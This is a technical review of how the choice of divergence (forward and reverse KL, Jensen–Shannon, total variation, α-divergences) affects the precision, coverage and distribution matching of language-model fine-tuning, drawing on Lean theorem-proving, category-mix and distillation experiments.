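Because reverse KL to a filter is infinite, training with reverse KL needs the tilted target, with β above zero. Some researchers instead set β to zero in RLVR and only maximise the success rate. Dymetman proves that the tilted target's own reverse KL to the filter is infinite at every positive β, so lowering β does not remove the problem. The reverse-KL experiments in *MaD-RL* (2026) similarly avoid infinite values by smoothing a peaked target.

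Dymetman also derives how reverse KL compares two policies. If π and π′ are correct with probability s and s′, and p_β is the tilted target, then

KL(π‖p_β) − KL(π′‖p_β) = (s′ − s)/β − [ KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a) ]

A positive result favours π′. As β shrinks, the first term grows without limit while the second stays the same, so even a tiny advantage in correctness eventually outweighs any loss of variety. In one of his five-answer examples, the first policy is correct 93% of the time and has a TV of 0.07 from the filter. The second is correct 98% of the time, but it puts most of its probability on one answer and has a TV of 0.54. From the probabilities he gives, reverse KL favours the first policy when β is above about 0.064 and the second when β is below that.

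### The α-DPG objective

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filter as the target and change the divergence instead. Their method, α-DPG, is f-DPG with the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The pseudo-reward is

[ (p/π)^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

The table compares it with the JS pseudo-reward, rescaled so that all rows are zero at p/π = 1 and have the same slope there.

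| Objective | p/π = 100 | p/π = 10 | p/π = 0.01 | Wrong answer (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 99 | 9 | −0.99 | −1 |
| α = 0.25 | 41 | 6.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| α = 0.5 (squared Hellinger) | 18 | 4.3 | −1.8 | −2 |
| α = 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 | −3.7 | −10 |
| α = 0.999 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −4.6 | −1,000 |
| JS | 7.8 | 3.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

At α = 0, α-DPG is the same as KL-DPG. A correct answer that the policy produces a hundred times too often then gets a score of −0.99, almost as low as a wrong answer. At α = 0.999, the difference between right and wrong answers is far larger than any difference among right ones. In practice, Kruszewski and colleagues drop the division by 1 − α, which changes a wrong answer's score from −1,000 to −1 and leaves correct answers near zero. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

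They explain the limit by splitting the divergence into two parts. If the policy is correct with probability s, and π₁ is its distribution over correct answers only, then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · D_α(π₁, p)

The first part penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong proportions among correct ones. For example, one policy might be correct 70% of the time with perfect proportions, while another is correct 75% of the time but omits half of the target's correct answers. The first policy is better at α = 0.5, with a divergence of 0.65 against 1.55, but the second is better at α = 0.999, with a divergence of about 251 against 300.

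After dropping the division, Kruszewski and colleagues clip the pseudo-reward at a maximum of M = 10 to protect training against noise. They report that without clipping, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or less. They then reduce noise further by subtracting a leave-one-out baseline from each answer's pseudo-reward. This baseline is the average pseudo-reward of the other answers to the same problem, and leaving out the answer itself keeps the gradient unbiased.

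The estimate of Z may limit the pseudo-reward even more than the clipping does. Z is the average of P/π over four answers that the policy generates for each problem. One answer's P/π can be at most 4 times that average, so the pseudo-reward could not exceed 3 and the clip would never apply. This is hard to reconcile with the reported instability, unless the instability occurred with another estimate of Z or the code does something slightly different. In a separate test, calculating Z in advance from 128 answers per problem produced no clear improvement.

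### The Lean experiment

The problems are mathematical statements written for Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook collection and kept 200 for testing. Each run had 200 training steps with 512 answers per step, or about 100,000 answers.

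They tried 13 values of α, from 0 to 0.999. The main baseline was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They ran it without a KL penalty, with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), and with a bonus for unlikely correct answers. They also compared against a method that optimises pass@k directly and three other policy-gradient methods, RLOO, ReMax and GPG.

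Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers. Pass@256 is the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. The last column gives the entropy of the choice of premises, which are the earlier theorems that a proof uses.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
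| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely answers | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.6 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
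| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Low α gave the best coverage over many attempts and high α gave the best precision on a single attempt, so no single divergence was best on both measures. For all but four of the 21 models in the full results, some other model was at least as good on both. The four exceptions were α-DPG with α set to 0.25, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.997.

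Kruszewski and colleagues draw a band of one bootstrap standard deviation around the frontier and test differences between models with a paired bootstrap. On 200 problems, the standard error of a single pass@256 score is between 2 and 3 percentage points. The α = 0.25 policy solves 177 problems and GRPO without a penalty solves 162, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But the α = 0.25 policy solves only four more problems than the reference model. Three problems reportedly became unsolvable after training, so seven others must have become solvable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time.

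A bootstrap on finished models does not measure variation between training runs. Between α = 0.96 and 0.97, pass@256 fell from 86.0% to 81.5%, which is hard to attribute to such a small change in the objective. RLOO, which is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, is nearly the same algorithm as α-DPG at α = 0.999, yet their pass@1 scores differ by 1.2 points. The broad trade-off is much larger than this noise, but the differences that place any one model on the frontier are not. α-DPG also had 13 attempts at reaching the frontier, more than any baseline had.

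### Sources of the trade-off

The filter target is 100% correct and solves every problem that the reference model can solve, so it has no trade-off between precision and coverage. The trade-off comes from how the trained policies fall short of it. These scores don't show which policy is closest to its target, however, because a policy that always gave the same correct proof for each problem would score 100% on both. Premise entropy doesn't settle this either, because it includes failed attempts. The target's entropy is therefore not the reference model's 4.14, and the lower value at α = 0.25 could be an improvement.

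Low α preserves variety partly because the policy can still learn from a group in which every answer is correct. Suppose the reference model writes two correct proofs equally often, but the policy now writes the first 90% of the time. In a group with three copies of the first and one of the second, the estimated p/π is 0.33 for the first proof and 3 for the second. At α = 0, the rare proof's pseudo-reward is higher by 2.67, so training makes that proof more likely again. At α = 0.999, the difference is only 0.002. With REINFORCE, all four answers have the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

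A second possible reason is that low α shifts training towards hard problems, which could raise pass@256 even without more variety among the answers to each problem. At the first step, when the policy equals the reference model, the average push towards the correct answers to a problem is proportional to Z^α, where Z is the reference model's success rate on that problem. A problem with an 80% success rate therefore gets about 80 times the weight of one with a 1% success rate when α is near 1, 9 times when α = 0.5, and the same weight when α = 0. When Z is estimated from four answers, the factor at α = 0 is about 25, because four attempts at the harder problem rarely include a success. Reweighting the problems under GRPO would show how much of the gain this shift explains.

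The results for GRPO also complicate the claim that reverse KL causes the loss of coverage. The steep loss occurred in the runs without a penalty, where GRPO maximises the success rate and has no target distribution. With β = 0.1, GRPO has a tilted target, which is correct 99.6% of the time even on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time. This version kept its coverage and scored about the same as forward KL at α = 0. Its pass@1 of 60.7% is far below the target's, so training may have stopped before the policy got close to the target, or the penalty may restrain the policy more in practice than the formula implies.

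Forward KL did much better here than in the 2023 word tasks, where it was usually the weakest objective. A likely reason is that on average 55% of the reference model's attempts are already correct, whereas only 0.1% of its texts in the word tasks contained "amazing". Correct answers are so common that one could also minimise forward KL by fine-tuning on the reference model's own correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent but did not include this simple method among their baselines. That comparison would have shown whether forward KL needs the policy's own samples to reach the same coverage.

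They propose another test, which starts α low and raises it during training. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path of training would affect how much variety remains. If the two policies ended up the same, the loss of variety would come from the minimum that high α favours within the model family.

### What the results imply for Jensen–Shannon

The Lean experiment included neither JS nor TV. The midpoint, α = 0.5, is the squared Hellinger distance, and no value of α corresponds to JS. In the table of pseudo-rewards, JS is close to α = 0.8 for a correct answer that the policy produces a hundred times too rarely, and close to α = 0.3 for a wrong answer. At the first step, JS would give a problem with an 80% success rate 14 times as much weight as one with a 1% success rate, which is near α = 0.6. TV would give it 80 times as much, like REINFORCE.

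Kruszewski and colleagues use a small example to show how even closely related divergences can differ. The second of three possible answers is wrong, and the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). They compare two policies, the almost even reference model (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and one with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| Divergence from the target | Even policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.42 | 0.57 |
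| Squared Hellinger (α = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| JS | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| TV | 0.34 | 0.40 |

JS agrees with Hellinger on the better policy, but only just, and TV disagrees with both.

If JS behaved like an intermediate α on Lean, it would probably give moderate precision and roughly the reference model's coverage. The middle of the range was not especially good there, since α = 0.75 gave the same pass@256 as α = 0.5 and a pass@1 two points higher, though a gap that small could be noise. This fits Go and colleagues' statement that no objective is best everywhere, but their suggestion of JS as a default remains untested on this task. Some researchers have used JS in reasoning training to penalize moving away from the starting model, rather than to match a target of correct answers.

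### Related experiments on other reasoning tasks

No one seems to have published a replication of α-DPG on another reasoning task so far, and Kruszewski and colleagues list their use of a single task and base model as a limitation. The most closely related work is *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026), which also trains a policy to match a distribution with an f-divergence. The target is an earlier copy of the policy, reweighted to favor answers with a higher advantage (reward minus a baseline). Li and Li replace that copy during training, so the target changes, and repeated reweighting can produce a much stronger preference for high rewards than any single step.

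In a test with 50 possible actions, Li and Li added a KL penalty to GRPO so that its theoretical optimum matched LAD's. LAD recovered all three peaks of the target, but GRPO put its probability on one action. A model with a separate parameter for each action can represent this target exactly, so the difference must come from training.

On six mathematics benchmarks, LAD averaged 40.1% correct against 37.3% for GRPO. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, LAD's pass@16 was 95.7% against GRPO's 93.3%, so it improved accuracy without losing coverage. These comparisons support matching a distribution rather than maximising a reward, but they don't isolate the effect of the divergence.

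*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) compares versions of GRPO built from different f-divergences, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The version labelled "Reverse KL" had a better average rank than the one labelled "KL" in five of the six combinations of model size and training set. When the smaller model was trained on LIMR, one of the three training sets, the two versions differed by at most about 2 percentage points on any benchmark. The ranks use only pass@1, on which high α also did best in Lean, so the study doesn't show whether the reverse-KL version lost coverage in exchange.

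## Experiments that match a chosen mix of answer categories

A verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, but some users also care how often a model gives each kind of right answer. For example, someone generating training data may want solutions split equally among five programming languages. The target is a short list of proportions, so there is no partition function to estimate. *MaD-RL*, released by researchers at Meta in September 2026, compares forward KL, reverse KL, JS and squared L2 on such targets. Squared L2 is half the sum of the squared differences between the model's proportions and the target proportions, and it is not an f-divergence. GAPO, an earlier method for making outputs more varied, uses essentially the same reward as squared L2 when the target is uniform.

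### How category counts become rewards

f-DPG needs the policy's probability for a single text, which the model can compute. The probability of a category is a sum over every text that belongs to it, which is far too many to add up, so the Meta researchers estimate it by counting:

1. Sample a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. Assign each answer to a category, such as the language it uses.
3. Divide each category's count by G to estimate its share, π.
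4. Give each answer a reward that depends on π and on the category's target share, p.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.

The rewards for the two KLs and JS are the f-DPG pseudo-rewards, applied to categories and shifted so that they are zero when p and π agree. The last two columns show the reward for a category with a target share of 20%.

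| Objective | Reward | 2 of 16 answers | 8 of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | p − π | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| JS | ½ log((1 + p/π)/2) | 0.13 | −0.18 |

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that GRPO can't use the simpler method of scoring the whole group by its distance from the target. Every answer in the group would get the same score, so subtracting the average would leave zero for all of them.

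### Bias in small groups

A count over 16 answers is a rough estimate of a share, and some of its error remains however many groups one averages over. The main reason is that each answer is part of its own count. If the policy produces a category 5% of the time, the average share that an answer in this category finds in its group is

1/16 + (15/16) · 0.05 ≈ 10.9%

The category therefore looks twice as common as it is, and its reward is too small. The table gives the resulting averages when the target share is 20%.

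| Objective | Reward from the true share | Average reward from counts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Forward KL | 3.00 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| JS | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Forward KL loses the largest part of its correction. Before GRPO subtracts the average, forward KL's expected update gives each category its target share times 1 − (1 − π)^G, the chance that the category appears in the group. For a category at 2%, this chance is 28% in a group of 16 and 48% in a group of 32.

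When a category is absent from the answers, none of the four objectives can reinforce it directly, because there is no answer to reward. If all the answers in a group fall into one category, their distributional rewards are equal and cancel out. In some of the Meta researchers' runs, a category in the target fell below 2% of answers. They list this as an important limitation of the method.

The curvature of the logarithm is another source of bias. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026) shows that when an answer's share π is estimated from a group of G samples, the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, by roughly (1 − π)/(2Gπ). At a share of 5% and a group of 16, that is about 0.6. In the games the paper studies, the reward is this logarithm, so the error penalises rare answers. The paper proves that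 a reward linear in the share, as with squared L2, avoids this bias. For the logarithm, no function of the answer's count in the group can make the worst-case error in the gradient shrink faster than 1/G². A table of rewards, computed before training with one entry for each possible count, reaches this rate. A simpler correction term works for common answers but fails for those that turn up about once per group.

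These proofs treat the count as independent of the answer being scored, but Mohri and colleagues' algorithm includes the answer in its own count, as MaD-RL does. Arabi and colleagues prove that self-counting biases even squared L2, by pushing the policy to concentrate on fewer outcomes, so they count only the other G − 1 answers. The reward for reverse KL contains a negative logarithm, whose curvature alone would favour rare categories. To first order, the self-counting error is twice as large and has the opposite sign, so rare categories still receive too little reward.

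MaD-RL corrects for neither effect. In its experiments, all the categories that a target allows have equal shares, and in that case the formula of Arabi and colleagues implies that self-counting leaves the minimum of squared L2 in place and only weakens the pull towards it. With a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the minimum in groups of 16 would move to about 52%, 30% and 18%. (This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arabi and colleagues leave out.)

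### Matching the mix alone

To remove correctness from the problem, the Meta researchers first wrote prompts on 64 topics that each have five correct answers, such as the names of the oceans, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to choose among them. The uniform target gives each answer 20%. The peaked target gives zero to the first two answers in alphabetical order and a third to each of the others. The prompt lists the five options in the closed-set form and omits them in the open-set form, where the model has to supply them.

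The 48 runs covered every combination of four objectives, two targets, two prompt forms and three random seeds. Each run had 6,000 steps and used groups of 32. The table shows the results on topics the model had not seen in training. The JS values cover only valid answers, and the percentage in brackets is the share of answers that were invalid.

| Training objective | Closed, uniform | Closed, peaked | Open, uniform | Open, peaked |
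|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 0.090 (0.7%) | 0.200 (0.8%) | 0.205 (11.3%) | 0.429 (10.7%) |
| Forward KL | 0.047 (1.9%) | 0.147 (3.1%) | 0.141 (18.1%) | 0.311 (24.4%) |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 (1.4%) | 0.185 (4.0%) | 0.142 (18.8%) | 0.414 (18.6%) |
| JS | 0.072 (0.6%) | 0.191 (1.0%) | 0.202 (11.3%) | 0.414 (9.8%) |

The researchers scored every policy by all four measures, which gives 16 comparisons. Policies trained with forward KL had the lowest mean divergence in all 16, and those trained with squared L2 had the highest in 14. The 16 results are not independent, because the same four groups of policies were measured in four ways. Still, forward-KL policies scored better on JS than policies trained with JS, and better on reverse KL than policies trained with reverse KL, so forward KL must have trained better.

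Forward KL probably did better here than in the 2023 study because the samples it needs are common. A category with a 20% share is missing from fewer than one in a thousand groups of 32 samples.

The results for the peaked target need more caution. A policy that gave all five options equal probability would have a JS of about 0.18, estimated from 32 answers per prompt. In the closed-set task, only forward KL did better than that on held-out topics. The fit was much closer on the training topics: 0.020 for forward KL, 0.041 for JS, 0.056 for reverse KL and 0.071 for squared L2. To do well on new topics, the model had to work out the alphabetical rule and apply it to unfamiliar lists, so the held-out scores depend heavily on how well each policy generalised, as well as on how closely it fit the target.

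JS gave few invalid answers, and the Meta researchers call it the best compromise between fit and validity in the closed-set task. No other objective beat it on both measures in any of the four columns. The same was true of forward KL, which had the best fit in every column. In three columns, at least one other objective beat reverse KL on both measures.

Whether JS is the better compromise depends on how much harm an invalid answer does. If invalid answers count as a sixth category with a target of zero, the total JS divergence from the target in the closed, uniform case is about 0.053 with forward KL and 0.074 with JS, so forward KL is still closer. A user whose software crashes on an invalid answer might prefer JS. The difference in validity could also come from the scale of the rewards, because the penalty for an invalid answer is fixed and has less effect when the other rewards are larger,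 as they are with the two KLs.

### Matching the mix while rewarding correct answers

In the main experiments of *MaD-RL*, the policy also had to solve problems. It solved mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems from CodeContests in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The prompts didn't name a language. The peaked target excluded English and Chinese in mathematics, and Python and C++ in programming.

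Left alone, the model answers almost entirely in English or Python, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five categories. They then trained for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 and the reward

α · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (distributional reward)

with α set to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.55. Control runs that rewarded only correctness drifted towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. Every run with a uniform target ended closer to uniform than any of these controls.

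Reverse KL now had the lowest median JS of the four objectives in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, and forward KL had the lowest in the sixth, CodeContests with the uniform target. On the peaked targets, reverse KL's medians were 0.0064 on GSM8K, 0.0065 on MATH and 0.0059 on CodeContests, compared with 0.0218, 0.0291 and 0.0949 for squared L2. The evidence for reverse KL comes mainly from these peaked targets, because with the uniform target all four objectives had medians below 0.008 on GSM8K and MATH, and on MATH the gaps were too small for the researchers to rank the objectives.

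The full results in the appendix show where JS ranked. The table averages these results over the four values of α, with three runs per value.

| Objective | GSM8K, uniform | MATH, uniform | CodeContests, uniform | GSM8K, peaked | MATH, peaked | CodeContests, peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.117 |
| Forward KL | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
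| Reverse KL | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| JS | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

The JS objective ranked third in five of the six columns and last in the other, even though JS divergence was also the evaluation measure. On MATH with the peaked target, it nearly tied with forward KL.

A failed run raises these averages but can have little effect on a median. If a policy drops one of the three categories in the peaked target and splits its answers evenly between the other two, its JS is 0.13. One such run out of three would add 0.044 to an average. On GSM8K with the peaked target, three of the four JS settings have averages between 0.045 and 0.053, so about one run in three at those settings may have dropped a category. Two squared-L2 settings and one forward-KL setting also reach this level, but no reverse-KL setting does. Confirming that runs dropped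 a category would require their individual results.

A good fit is also weaker evidence here than in the synthetic task. The reported noise floor, 0.0006 for the uniform target, is consistent with category shares pooled over all 800 test answers in a run. With pooled shares, a policy could have the right overall mix even if it always solved one problem in Hindi and another in French. The reward discourages this because it applies to each prompt separately, but four answers per problem are too few to check whether it happens.

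Matching the mix cost some accuracy. The table compares the range of median pass@1 across objectives and targets with training on correctness alone.

| Dataset | With a target mix | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of this drop probably comes directly from the targets, since the fine-tuned starting model solved 46.5% of the problems it answered in C++ and only 15.1% of those it answered in Go. The researchers can't separate this effect from changes in skill within each language, because each policy chose which problems to answer in which language. On the peaked targets, reverse KL was both more accurate and closer to the target than forward KL and JS. Squared L2 kept higher accuracy but fit the targets much less closely.

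### Possible causes of the reversal

Forward KL did best when matching was the only goal, and reverse KL did best on the peaked targets when correctness was also rewarded. The Meta researchers say their experiments do not isolate the cause of this difference. Besides the correctness reward, the two settings differ in group size, length of training and starting model. The excluded categories also change with the topic in the synthetic task but stay the same for every mathematics or programming problem.

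Differences in reward scale could explain much of the reversal. In the synthetic task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most of these differences. When the reward also includes correctness, a small distributional reward has less influence at the same α. Suppose 4 of 16 programs are in C++, which the peaked target excludes, and 2 of 16 are in Go, whose target share is one third. The table shows how much more distributional reward a Go program receives than a C++ program, before and after weighting. The reverse KL values assume that smoothing gives C++ a target share of 1%.

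| Objective | Advantage of Go | Weighted at α = 0.9 | Weighted at α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4.2 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Forward KL | 2.7 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| JS | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Squared L2 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Correctness advantage of C++ | | 0.28 | 0.17 |

At α = 0.9, only reverse KL outweighs the better chance of a correct answer in C++, though forward KL comes close. At α = 0.55, all four do. Average fit on CodeContests with the peaked target follows the same order as this table at every value of α. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.55, the average improved from 0.045 to 0.012 for JS and from 0.218 to 0.055 for squared L2. At α = 0.9, squared L2 ended further from the target than an even spread over the five languages, which would have a JS of 0.16.

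GSM8K doesn't fit this account as well, because JS did best there at α = 0.9. But the general pattern suggests that equal values of α did not give the four objectives equal influence. To find out how much of reverse KL's advantage remains, one could multiply the JS reward by four, so that it matches the KL rewards near the target, or compare the objectives at equal accuracy. The Meta researchers found that changing α affected the fit about as much as changing the divergence did.

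All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and targets with five categories. They are weak evidence about whole texts, where the policy can miss far more of the target. However, measuring results by JS is less risky here than for whole texts, because forward KL ranked first on all four measures in the synthetic task.

### Total variation and supervised forward KL

MaD-RL has no TV objective, but Arabi and colleagues compared a TV reward with a squared L2 reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to sample from distributions described in the prompt, such as a biased coin or a binomial distribution, and used groups of 64 responses. As in TV-DPG, the TV reward depends only on the sign of the mismatch.

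The total variation (TV) reward and the squared L2 reward did about equally well on most types of distribution, with final median TVs of 0.15 and 0.13. On Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes, the final TV was 0.60 with the TV reward and 0.10 with squared L2. When an outcome should occur less than about once per group, the sign of the TV reward depends only on whether another answer in the group has the same outcome. An outcome with a target of 0.1% therefore keeps a positive average reward until the policy produces it about 1.1% of the time.

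Arabi and colleagues also tried supervised training on the exact target probabilities, which minimises forward KL without sampling noise. This fit the training distributions better than squared L2 did, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 48%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 51% to 28%. Squared L2 with GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. The two runs differ in training method as well as in divergence, so forward KL itself may have little to do with the lower scores.

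The targets in MaD-RL have no rare categories apart from the excluded ones, so a TV reward would probably have performed much like squared L2 in the synthetic task. It might have done better with correctness added, because its reward of +0.5 or −0.5 would give Go an advantage of 1 over C++ in the example above, more than JS or squared L2 would.

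## Experiments that match a teacher model

In distillation, a student model (the policy π) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher model (the target distribution p). Developers often use distillation to make a small model behave like a large one, but the teacher can also be a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt.

Distillation is a useful check on the earlier experiments because a teacher's probabilities already add up to one, so there is no Z to estimate. At any point in a text, researchers can compute both models' probabilities for every next token and differentiate the divergence exactly. If forward KL did badly on the 2023 word tasks because of the huge weights on rare samples, it should do better in distillation.

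### The push on a single token

If w(v) is the f-DPG pseudo-reward, now computed for a single token v, gradient descent pushes the score that the softmax receives for v by

π(v) · [ w(v) − E_π[w] ]

For forward KL, w(v) is p(v)/π(v), so the push simplifies to p(v) − π(v), which is never larger than 1. The table shows the push for a two-token vocabulary. A positive value makes the token more probable.

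| Divergence | Teacher 90%, student 0.1% | Teacher 0.1%, student 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.90 | −0.50 |
| Reverse KL | +0.009 | −1.73 |
| TV | +0.001 | −0.25 |
| JS | +0.003 | −0.14 |

Forward KL promotes the missing token about 100 times as strongly as reverse KL does. f-DPG would apply this push only through rare samples, but distillation applies it at every step. Reverse KL pushes hardest against a token that the teacher rejects. JS is weak in both columns, even when multiplied by four to match the KLs near the target. An optimiser such as Adam evens out the overall size of the updates, but not the balance between missing and unwanted tokens.

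These numbers suggest that forward KL should be good at teaching a student something new and reverse KL at removing a habit.

### Per-token losses and the source of the texts

Distillation losses usually compare the teacher and student models at each position of a text and add up the results. Researchers therefore have to choose where the text comes from, which can matter as much as the choice of divergence.

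Zucchet and Linderman show that two combinations are equivalent to a KL divergence between whole texts. Forward KL on teacher-written texts equals KL(p‖π), and reverse KL on student-written texts equals KL(π‖p). For the second,

KL(π‖p) = E_π[ Σₜ KL( π(·∣prefix) ‖ p(·∣prefix) ) ]

where the prefix is everything before position t. This works because the log-ratio of two text probabilities is the sum of the log-ratios of their tokens. JS has no such rule. Its sum over a text of 100 tokens can reach 69, while the JS between two distributions over whole texts never exceeds 0.69. A distillation result for JS is therefore only indirect evidence about JS-DPG.

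Even for reverse KL, this training only partly matches f-DPG. When the student generates the training texts, most training code leaves out each token's effect on what the student writes next. Zucchet and Linderman compare this to reinforcement learning that credits each token only for its immediate effect. f-DPG credits every token for the whole text.

*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen et al., 2023) derived per-token losses for forward KL, reverse KL, JS and TV, and tested them on four text-generation datasets. It reported that the symmetric losses, JS and TV, helped the student learn the teacher's distribution better. It is one of the few distillation studies to include TV.

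Agarwal and colleagues, in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, separated the divergence from the source of the texts. Their loss, which Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, also use, is

(1 − λ) · E_teacher texts[D] + λ · E_student texts[D]

where λ is the share of student-written texts and D is a generalised JS that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. In a summarisation test with student-written texts, Agarwal and colleagues found that diversity fell as they moved towards reverse KL. Mode-seeking divergences often gave better summaries at a sampling temperature of 1, but the differences narrowed at lower temperatures.

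### Opposite winners in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compare forward and reverse KL with everything else held fixed, and they disagree.

*CRISP* (2026) describes a method for shortening a model's reasoning. The teacher is a copy of the student, Qwen3-8B, prompted to give a concise solution. The student writes the texts without that instruction, and a copy of the current student replaces the teacher every 50 steps. The training problems come from mathematics competitions.

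*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also uses the student as its own teacher, but includes the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. Training runs both models on the reference answer from the dataset, so neither has to generate text. After each update, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned either 400 facts from news published after its original training or how to call software tools.

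Haffoudhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to identify which entity an ambiguous name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" is the planet or the element. The teacher was a fixed model with 26 billion parameters. They trained the smaller model on Wikipedia and tested it on four fan wikis on subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego.

| Study | Texts | Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
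|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRISP* | Student | MATH-500 | 5.7% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| *CRISP* | Student | AIME 2024 | 0.4% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reference answers | New facts | 38.0% | 11.0% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reference answers | Tool use | 66.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Haffoudhi and colleagues | Teacher | Entities | 83.7% | 82.7% | – |
| Haffoudhi and colleagues | Student | Entities | 83.8% | 77.9% | – |

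In *CRISP*, Qwen3-8B collapsed when trained with forward KL, and the effect is too large to be noise. Before training, the model solved 95.7% of MATH-500 and 76.2% of AIME 2024. After 99 steps with forward KL, it wrote rambling answers close to the 30,000-token limit. Reverse KL and JS both shortened the answers without causing a collapse. On MATH-500, the average length fell from 4,884 tokens to 3,339 with reverse KL and 3,281 with JS.

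*CRISP* uses reverse KL by default on the grounds that JS compresses slightly less. The answer lengths barely support this, since the JS answers were shorter on MATH-500 and only 57 tokens longer on AIME 2024. Reverse KL was more accurate on both tests, but AIME has just 30 problems. With eight attempts at each, the gap there was eight correct answers out of 240.

The reason for the collapse is less clear. *CRISP* attributes it to a gradient that depends on the teacher's probabilities regardless of how far the student has drifted. But once the softmax is taken into account, the push on token v is p(v) − π(v), which shrinks as the two models' probabilities get closer. *CRISP* also argues that the drift compounds because the teacher is an outdated copy of the student, but the teacher had been replaced only once by step 99.

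Another possibility is that forward KL made the student slightly too random. If each position had a 0.1% chance of a stray token, 98% of 4,000-token texts would contain at least one, and the student would then continue from its own mistake. A run with forward KL and a frozen teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the student initially answered only 1.5% of the news questions correctly. It therefore gave the correct answers very little probability, which is where reverse KL does least to raise it. Forward KL raised the score to 38% (152 of 400 questions), and reverse KL raised it to 11% (44 of 400). The gap was smaller on tool use, where the student already scored 34%. The tool-use test has only 97 items, but across five random seeds forward KL averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6.

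Zhu and colleagues kept the training settings they had used with forward KL, including a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁵. Zucchet and Linderman's results suggest that this rate may have hurt reverse KL. In their self-distillation test on GSM8K with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, reverse KL fell below the untrained model's accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while mixtures closer to forward KL kept improving up to 3·10⁻⁵. The student generated the texts in that test, so it is only loosely comparable to Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but a smaller learning rate might have narrowed the gap on new facts.

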